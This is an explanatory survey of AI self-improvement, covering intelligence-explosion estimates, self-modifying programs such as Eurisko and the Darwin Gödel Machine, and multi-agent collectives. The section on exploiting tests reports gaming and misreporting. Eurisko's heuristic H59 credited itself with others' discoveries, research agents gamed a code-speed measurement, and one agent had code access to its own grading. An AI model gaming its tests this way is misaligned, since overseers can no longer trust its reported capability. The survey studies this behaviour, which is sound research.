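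Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson estimated r at about 1.7, adjusted down from a starting figure of 3. He also considered the possibility that r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits, which he placed about ten orders of magnitude away (a factor of ten billion). In that case, r would drop by 0.17 for each tenfold gain and reach 1 after a gain of roughly 13,000-fold. Progress would slow from there, with most of the possible improvement still to come.

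Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, combined r with estimates of two other quantities. They put the initial jump in the speed of software progress when AI takes over the research between 2-fold and 32-fold, and the distance to the limits of software between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. They then ran many simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges, which are judgements informed by limited data.

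Known errors could bias the estimates of r in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware. Most estimates also leave out better scaffolds and improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise r. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, describe both biases but do not say which is larger.

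Even a reliable estimate of r would not settle the question, because research effort might not rise in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure directly how much it rises. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Based on how scores have risen with computing power, doubling A adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress accelerates without more people or hardware only if research effort at least doubles over those 4.5 points, which they estimate requires growth of about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point since early 2025. At that rate, doubling A would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

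### Whether experiments need more computing power

The growth law assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can add AI workers more easily than chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, OpenAI will have enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if each AI takes as much computing power to run as it does now. Leading companies currently employ thousands. Even with λ = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up software progress 126-fold if they could all run the experiments they wanted.

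Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula such as

effective research = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is labour, K is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. If ρ (rho) is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1, effective research never exceeds 2^(−1/ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the case of ρ = −0.2, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 2-fold at ρ = −1 and about 1,000-fold at ρ = −0.1. The research group Epoch, quoted in the same piece, knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on both inputs together.

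Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute computing power and researchers for each other. If substitution is easy, companies should shift their spending towards computing power when it gets cheaper compared with researchers' salaries. In their baseline model, the two inputs were strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power need not stop an acceleration. Their other model accounts for experiments on the most advanced systems getting more expensive as those systems grow. In that model, the two were strong complements, with almost no possibility of replacing one with the other, so extra AI researchers without extra chips would achieve very little. The data on wages and research computing were limited and supported opposite conclusions depending on the model.

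The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether useful experiments have to be as large as the models they are meant to improve. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 100 experiments a year at the scale of its best model. If software efficiency doubles, it could run 200 experiments on models as capable as the old one. But if it uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same computing power, and only experiments on models that capable are informative, it can still run just 100.

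There is evidence on both sides. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so or look for improvements that need fewer experiments. But some improvements barely show up in small tests. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they use little. An AI that tested it only on small models might have underrated it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. This suggests that OpenAI finds experiments valuable, though it does not show how far extra labour could replace them.

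Research could still speed up a lot even if there is a ceiling on its speed. At 30 times the present pace, a year of software progress would take about 12 days. But if the complementary model is right, there might be almost no initial jump.

Training time could be another constraint, since training a leading model can take three months or more. In the worked case with λ = 1.2, the eleventh doubling of AI efficiency would take three months, and each later one would have to take less time than it now takes to train one such model. Companies could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or use efficiency gains to shorten training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

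Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Making AI cheaper increases the work it can do on its own tasks, while making it more capable reduces the number left to people. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the software. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half. They expect this imbalance to produce growth spurts that accelerate and then fade.

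These limits all apply to the case where nobody buys more hardware. If better AI earns its developers more money, they can spend it on chips and data, and progress might accelerate even when software improvements alone could not sustain the acceleration. That process would probably be slower, because it depends on building factories and data centres.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

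Thorstad argues against a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the general intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits eventually stop growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing resources behind it.

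Thorstad's main example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Thorstad uses this against Bostrom, who had cited Moore's law as evidence of falling recalcitrance. But the growth law already includes diminishing returns, through β, and they prevent acceleration only if they are strong enough. An 18-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which makes r about 5. The value for labour alone would be lower, since this measure of effort includes spending on equipment, but the example hardly shows that diminishing returns always prevent acceleration.

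The example is also weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, but the 18-fold increase is in the effort per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. Thorstad's objection that transistors are not units of intelligence is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

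He supports this with a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

How serious this is depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. More importantly, AI research can accelerate without intelligence growing exponentially on any scale, as long as research effort rises fast enough as software improves. Running twice as many copies of the same AI could achieve that without making any of them more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation already allows for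 scores that rise by only a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power. Its result depends on how much more research each extra point makes possible.

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. The whole algorithm can then become at most ten times as fast. This is a good reason to expect growth spurts, but that limit rises if AI learns to do some of the remaining tenth. A theoretical study co-written by Davidson and cited by Chan and colleagues found that automation could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, so for now the study shows only that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth.

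Thorstad's best argument is about how long acceleration would have to last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that gains in intelligence lead to proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, pointing out that Alan Turing designed a computer although he was not vastly more able than an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. The same objection applies to the estimates of r, which come from a short period of human research with rapidly growing hardware. Thorstad also warns against projecting past acceleration into the future. For example, world population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 had it reaching infinity by 2026, but growth slowed long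 before then.

Researchers who take fast progress seriously accept much of this. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve because frictions would slow it long before it could reach infinity, but they say nobody knows when those frictions would take effect. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends a weaker hypothesis: a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. That could be true even if Thorstad is right about the stronger hypothesis. If r started at 1.7 and declined as Davidson supposed, progress would accelerate until software was thousands of times more efficient, and then slow, as Thorstad expects.

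## Programs that rewrite their own code

A program that rewrites its own code needs a source of sensible changes and a way to decide which ones to keep. Eurisko, written around 1980, made small changes to its own rules and kept those that turned out to be useful. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would make a change only after proving that it helps. Recent systems get their changes from a foundation model and test the results.

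### Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to discover mathematical concepts. AM altered the definitions of concepts it already had. Each definition was a short piece of Lisp code that checked whether something was an example of the concept. To generalise "set of sets", for instance, AM could replace "set" with "list" in this code and look for examples of the new concept. It had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to try. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its changes produced fewer useful concepts.

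Lenat blamed AM's failure on its inability to find new heuristics for the areas it reached, and built Eurisko to find them. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that the program stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so it could apply one heuristic to another. Each item had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which Eurisko adjusted according to how useful the item had been. At first almost every altered heuristic was useless, because a change to a long piece of code usually broke it. Lenat then divided the code among many small labelled slots, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and the changes started to make sense.

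In one case, Eurisko tried to generalise a successful heuristic called H12 by replacing AND with OR in its conditions. The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was never relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions. That rule performed well enough to become permanent. The failed change therefore altered how the program made later changes, which is strong self-improvement on a very small scale.

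Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits designing a fleet of spaceships. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. It won again in 1982 with a different fleet, after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. Each morning he had gone through the night's results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked.

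The program did less well in mathematics. After 500 hours it had evaluated about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly, or that he had represented it too rigidly.

Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled what it did next, but Lenat reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". He attributed the bugs partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming. Eurisko could vary a piece of code with little information about its purpose, so it depended on a representation in which small changes tended to be meaningful. A new subject required new kinds of slot, which Eurisko rarely invented. Eurisko also needed someone to remove its bad ideas.

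Four years later, Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had not fulfilled its promise and that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Lenat came to believe that such programs stopped producing new ideas because they contained too little knowledge about the world, and spent the following decades building a large database of common-sense knowledge.

### The Gödel machine

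Eurisko judged a change by its past results, which could mislead it. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter standard. His machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber listed the machine's parts in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI. It starts with a set of axioms, statements that it takes as true, about its hardware, its own software and whatever is known about its environment. It also has a utility function, a formula for how good an outcome is, such as the total reward it can expect in the future. A proof searcher then works systematically through pairs of a program and a proof. When it finds a proof that switching to the program would increase utility, the machine switches. The condition for a new program p is

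E[U | switch to p now] > E[U | keep searching],

where U is utility and E is its expected value according to the axioms.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A local improvement that would prevent a larger one therefore fails the test, which is why Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal. The guarantee is only as reliable as the axioms and the utility function. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

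Such proofs are rarely available for the changes that matter in a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. Whether this seemingly certain improvement helps depends on the task and how the foundation model was trained, and a tool that suits one agent can confuse another. A proof would need axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool's output. Even where a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Yampolskiy described this kind of exhaustive search as theoretically optimal but not computationally feasible.

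Schmidhuber argued in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "then humans will not find one either". That is true only if the humans also require a proof. Engineers regularly improve software by trying a change and measuring the result, and a machine that made only provably useful changes would miss most of the improvements they find.

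### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Unlike Lenat, they also had foundation models that could write sensible changes to a program. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which reviews this line of work, nobody had a feasible version of the Gödel machine until such models could power capable agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a foundation model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each round has four steps.

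1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

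Testing an agent is expensive, so the system starts each one on 10 tasks and gives 50 more to those that pass. In the main experiment, an agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the top two in the archive was tested on more tasks, for a total of 200.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that an agent solves by editing existing programs. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, and the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

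Most of the useful changes were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file and to replace an exact piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a foundation model choose the best. The details of a change mattered a great deal. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reports that two agents both tried to add more precise editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

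Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts missing. Li and colleagues collected the scores, which for Polyglot come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

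The third row is the most relevant to seed AI. In that version the original agent wrote all the changes, so the improver stayed the same. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when the improved agents wrote the changes. About a third of the full system's gain therefore seems to have come from having better improvers. A likely reason is that the improved agents made fewer damaging edits. In the full system 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote all the changes.

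This is evidence of strong self-improvement, but the effect may be smaller or larger than it appears, because the gap on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50 and results vary from run to run. The archive made a bigger difference than the better improvers did. Without it, the system could not return to older agents, so one bad change could hold back everything that followed. Two of the agents in the line that led to the best one scored lower than their parents.

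The foundation model stayed frozen, so all the gains came from the scaffold. The agents' changes also carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. This suggests that much of the newer model's ability went unused with the simple scaffold. Better scaffolds can draw on that ability, but the gains should shrink as less of it is left unused.

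The benchmarks and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents were also fixed. The best agent matched the best openly available agent on SWE-bench but fell short of the leading commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether a longer run would have closed the gap. They wanted later versions to retrain the foundation model as well, but did not attempt this because of the computing power and complexity involved.

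### An experiment with AI research agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved at fixing software, which is only part of AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system intended to make an agent better at research itself. In its inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a way to score it, and tries to raise the score. In its outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one.

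The tasks covered training machine learning models, designing algorithms for hard optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. For each task, the research agent could see one score while it worked, but its grade depended on a hidden score that used different data. The grade of an agent a was the average

g(a) = (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)) / T,

where r(t) is the hidden score of the solution it submitted for task t, and T is the number of tasks. The system kept a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far. Every agent had the same budget in dollars for each task, which covered both its use of the foundation model and the cost of running its code. An agent therefore could not win simply by spending more.

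Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs also improved the agent, but the system accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

Picking the highest of many noisy grades favours lucky agents, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including one that involved improving a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. But on two of the four, the agent accepted at step 47 did better than the final one from step 85.

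The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies, and every five steps it tried its best solution under a different strategy. It also stopped including its full history in every request to the foundation model, which made requests about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for attempts. Another addition, meant to guard against lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent picked. Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which parts of the final agent account for its performance.

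The paper calls this process recursive self-improvement because each accepted agent became the starting point for the next rewrite. But the human-built agent did all the rewriting over the eight days, so the main run showed only that an AI agent can make a similar agent better at research. In the follow-up experiment described earlier, one of the new agents did the rewriting, and its final score was no better than the human-built agent's. It came close to that score sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but with three runs each the difference could be chance.

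### Systems that edit the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable for a coding agent, since rewriting itself is a programming task. It would be much less reasonable for an agent graded on its poetry, because writing better poems would not make it better at editing code.

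*Hyperagents* (2026) presents a system designed to avoid this limitation. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent writes the changes. Both belong to a single program that the meta agent can edit, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. For example, it could add a step that checks why earlier changes failed before it proposes another. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive but makes the whole procedure for producing changes editable.

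Gödel Agent, an earlier system, also edits its own improvement procedure. According to Ren and colleagues, it does this by replacing parts of its program while the program runs. It doesn't keep an archive of earlier versions, which makes it harder to recover from a bad change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that both systems made gains in more than one field. These gains show that the method works outside programming, but finding out how much came from editing the improvement procedure would require comparing each system with a version whose procedure is fixed.

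STOP, a system from 2024, applies a simple improving program to that program's own code. It judges each new version by the quality of the solutions the version then produces, so it selects directly for the ability to improve. Li and colleagues point out that STOP changes only this program, the scaffold, and leaves the language model fixed. Judging versions this way is closer to what a seed AI needs than scoring them on programming tasks, but each test takes longer because the new version has to improve something before STOP can judge it.

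Researchers have also designed better methods for these systems to improve themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Zhou and colleagues describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, which compares an agent's work on a task with that of an agent from another line of descent and uses the differences to suggest changes. A system that came up with such a method itself, and then used it successfully, would be much closer to a seed AI.

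### How a program can exploit its test

A program that keeps any change that raises its test score may keep changes that don't make it more capable. Suppose one change lets an agent solve two more tasks out of 100, while another lets it pass ten more without solving them, perhaps by giving special answers that the test accepts. A system that selects changes only by score will keep the second. Later versions then inherit the trick, and further changes may build on it.

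In Eurisko, a heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat was excited and examined it, but could not at first see what it was doing so well. He eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its worth rose for work done entirely by other heuristics.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he added. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it. This solved the problem but limited how much the program could modify itself. The systems of 2025 and 2026 have a similar limit when they keep their tests fixed.

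Agents can exploit a test even if it stays fixed. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this by having their agents write faster code for graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each piece of code ran by itself. The researchers then put the code into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. The first research agent exploited the measurement in 55% of 38 cases, the final research agent in 32%, and the human-built agent in 39%.

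The fall is encouraging because the system never selected for it. Hidden scores may have helped, since a trick that works only on the visible score does not raise an agent's grade. But the researchers did not identify which changes caused the fall. The final agent still exploited the measurement in almost a third of cases, and its advantage over the human-built agent was only about three cases.

The same agent also contained a fix for one of its own tests. The script that scored one task failed on every case if a single case failed, and the outer agent added code that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was legitimate, but it means that the agent's code could affect how the system graded it, and an agent with that access could also make its test easier. Part of the rise in its grade may have come from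 the repair, although this would not explain its results on the four outside benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their agents were exploiting a benchmark by testing them on another they had not trained on. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. The best agent from Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20%. Tricks specific to one test can't easily explain the first result, but agents could still exploit a weakness shared by both benchmarks, and the check would miss any harm that neither measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something like safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation.

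### Which systems became better improvers

Of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine provides the best evidence of strong self-improvement, because its agents improved further when they wrote their own changes than when the first agent wrote them all. Eurisko learned some rules about making better rules, but Lenat's daily corrections make it impossible to tell how much the program improved by itself. The Gödel machine would be capable of strong self-improvement if it could find the proofs it needs. AIDE² clearly produced better research agents, but those agents have not been shown to be better at improving other agents. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can change their improvement procedure, so strong self-improvement is possible, but that ability doesn't establish that it occurred.

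The Darwin Gödel Machine's better improvers raised the final score over 80 rounds, but they worked with the same foundation model and the same kind of test throughout. Even this advantage therefore does not show that progress would keep speeding up.

Some systems change the model itself. SEAL, which Zhou and colleagues also describe, has a language model write its own training material. The system trains the model on this material, measures the updated model's performance, and rewards the model for writing material that improves it. The model can therefore get better at producing its own updates, a form of strong self-improvement that changes the weights. People still choose the training method and the tasks that measure success. Each trial also requires some training, so applying this approach to a company's largest models would be much more expensive than editing a scaffold.

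## When a group of AI systems can do more than its best member

A group of AI systems has collective intelligence if it produces better results together than its best member would produce alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces on task x by itself, and g is what the group produces under the interaction structure I, which covers who sees whose work and what happens to it. Beating the average member is not enough. Li and colleagues also require that nobody has fixed a hierarchy or protocol in advance. That would exclude most companies and laboratories, so the condition is more useful without this extra requirement.

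Adding agents helps a group do more than its best member only if the agents' work differs and the group can use the differences. Suppose that ten agents each have a 30% chance of solving a problem, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But if the group can't tell which answer is right and picks one at random, its chance is still 30%. If the ten are copies that always fail on the same problems, the chance is 30% even if the group can always recognize a correct answer.

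A fair comparison also has to account for computing power. Ten agents use about ten times as much as one, and a single agent that made ten independent attempts would also have a 97% chance of finding the answer at least once.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a group of lesser intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing intellect or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

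Each form suits different tasks. Speed is most useful for a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, because a thousand agents can't start step 50 until someone has finished step 49. A collective does best when a problem divides into parts that its members can solve in parallel and check separately. Bostrom's examples were building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain. Quality matters for problems that lesser minds could not in practice solve, however many there were and however fast they thought.

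Collective superintelligence requires much more than collective intelligence. Two mediocre agents that do slightly better together than apart have collective intelligence but are far from superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues set a similarly high standard for any form of superintelligence. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

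Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that AI may blur the distinction between a group and an individual. Six people can't join their brains together, so they can only work on a problem together by talking to each other. A given amount of computing power, however, could run six small AIs, one large one or something in between. His comparison of one human with six chimpanzees suggests that the large AI would be the better choice if extra computing power made a mind better in kind, not just somewhat faster and more accurate.

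AI systems can also share far more with each other than people can. According to Genewein and colleagues, a copy of an AI can include everything the original remembers, and copies of one model can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. If they did this continuously, the number of agents would depend on how we define an agent, as Good foresaw.

### How groups gain

Division of labour lets a group do work that would overload one agent. A foundation model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a group can work with more material than any one member could. Members can also specialise. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then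 combines the results.

Hall's argument from the scientific community relied on diversity, which widens the search for solutions and keeps some people working on unpopular ideas. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of stomach ulcers. Most researchers blamed ulcers on excess acid for decades, while a few kept working on the correct explanation, bacteria. Diversity also lets some members be cautious while others pursue ideas that will probably fail, and one researcher would find it difficult to do both.

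Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, that on a sufficiently hard problem, a diverse group can be expected to do better than a group of the best individual problem solvers. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while a member with a different method can continue from where another stopped. But in Hong and Page's model, everyone can recognise a better solution once someone has found it. Members of real groups often can't, and then a member with a different method may lead the others away from a good answer.

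Checking lets a group discard mistakes. If three agents independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%. A reliable test is much better than a vote, because the group then needs only one member to find the right answer. Shared memory also helps, by saving members from repeating each other's work and letting each start from the best result so far.

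### How groups lose

Communication takes time and computing power. If every agent talks to every other, a group of n agents needs n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100. If one of the 100 acts as a manager and the others talk only to it, the group needs just 99, but the manager may become a bottleneck. Messages also lose information, since an agent has to summarize what it knows and may leave out a detail that another agent needs.

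Correlated errors limit the value of extra members. Suppose that n agents estimate some quantity and average their answers, and let s be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The group is then only as accurate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

independent agents. If s is 0.5, 100 agents are worth slightly less than two independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than two. If s is 0.1, the limit is ten. Agents that run on the same foundation model learned from the same data, so their errors are probably quite strongly correlated. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much copies of one model can gain from working together, even if each receives different instructions.

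Agents can also copy each other's mistakes. If one agent writes a false result into the shared memory, twenty others may build on it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Singer and Garzino Demo cite models of scientific communities in which closely connected, uniform groups settle too early on the first idea that looks promising. Splitting the group into partly separate teams reduces this risk, but the teams repeat some of each other's work.

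### Experiments with organised groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of groups with single agents. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone and in groups of up to four agents on six kinds of task. Groups and single agents had the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so each member of a group had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

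The groups took four forms. In the simplest, the agents worked independently and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator divided up the work and combined the results. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The average success rates for single agents and the first two kinds of group were:

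| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. A single agent went through sources one at a time, while the members of a group could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks required a few steps in a fixed order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. A group with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and it used up its steps on messages. Debating groups did slightly better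 than one agent on web research (35%) and office work (66%). Across all the tasks and all four kinds of group, using a group lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

Kim and colleagues found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Above that rate, a group has less room to improve on the single agent, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. But groups that debated did better than single agents on office work, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold explains less than half of the variation in results, and the software and command-line results each come from only 20 tasks.

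If the pattern holds, better foundation models will reduce the benefit of using a group on any given task. They may also make harder tasks feasible, where single agents again fail most of the time and a group can help more.

The paper also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for groups with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. The share of tasks a group failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share that a single agent failed. The comparison still favours having an orchestrator check the work.

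Four agents are too few to show what happens in large groups. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing problems, with three openly available models and three ways of communicating. Each agent received an equal share of the data for a problem, and the agents had to exchange information until every one of them could give the correct answer. One easy problem was to find the largest number in the data, and a hard one was to sort all of it.

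With one of the models, even teams of two had success rates 15–49% lower than that of a single agent given all the data. On the harder problems, the success rates of teams of 50 were 80–100% lower. The agents usually communicated enough but failed to combine the information. On the easiest problems, the strongest model scored 88% on a measure that gives partial credit, but only 62% of its agents' final answers were right. Splitting up data that one agent could handle puts a group at a disadvantage, so the experiment is better evidence of how much coordination hurts performance than of whether groups are worthwhile. A group would be most useful when there is too much data for any one agent, and in that case the single agent's score would also fall.

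A larger group can produce more in total while each member contributes less. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a study of agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves, doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents raised the number of tasks completed for most models. But efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, because the agents struggled to deal with requests and submit finished work in time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies the same problem in software development. Its title refers to Fred Brooks' book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The paper suggests limiting which agents talk to each other, so that the group can still work in parallel without every agent having to communicate with every other.

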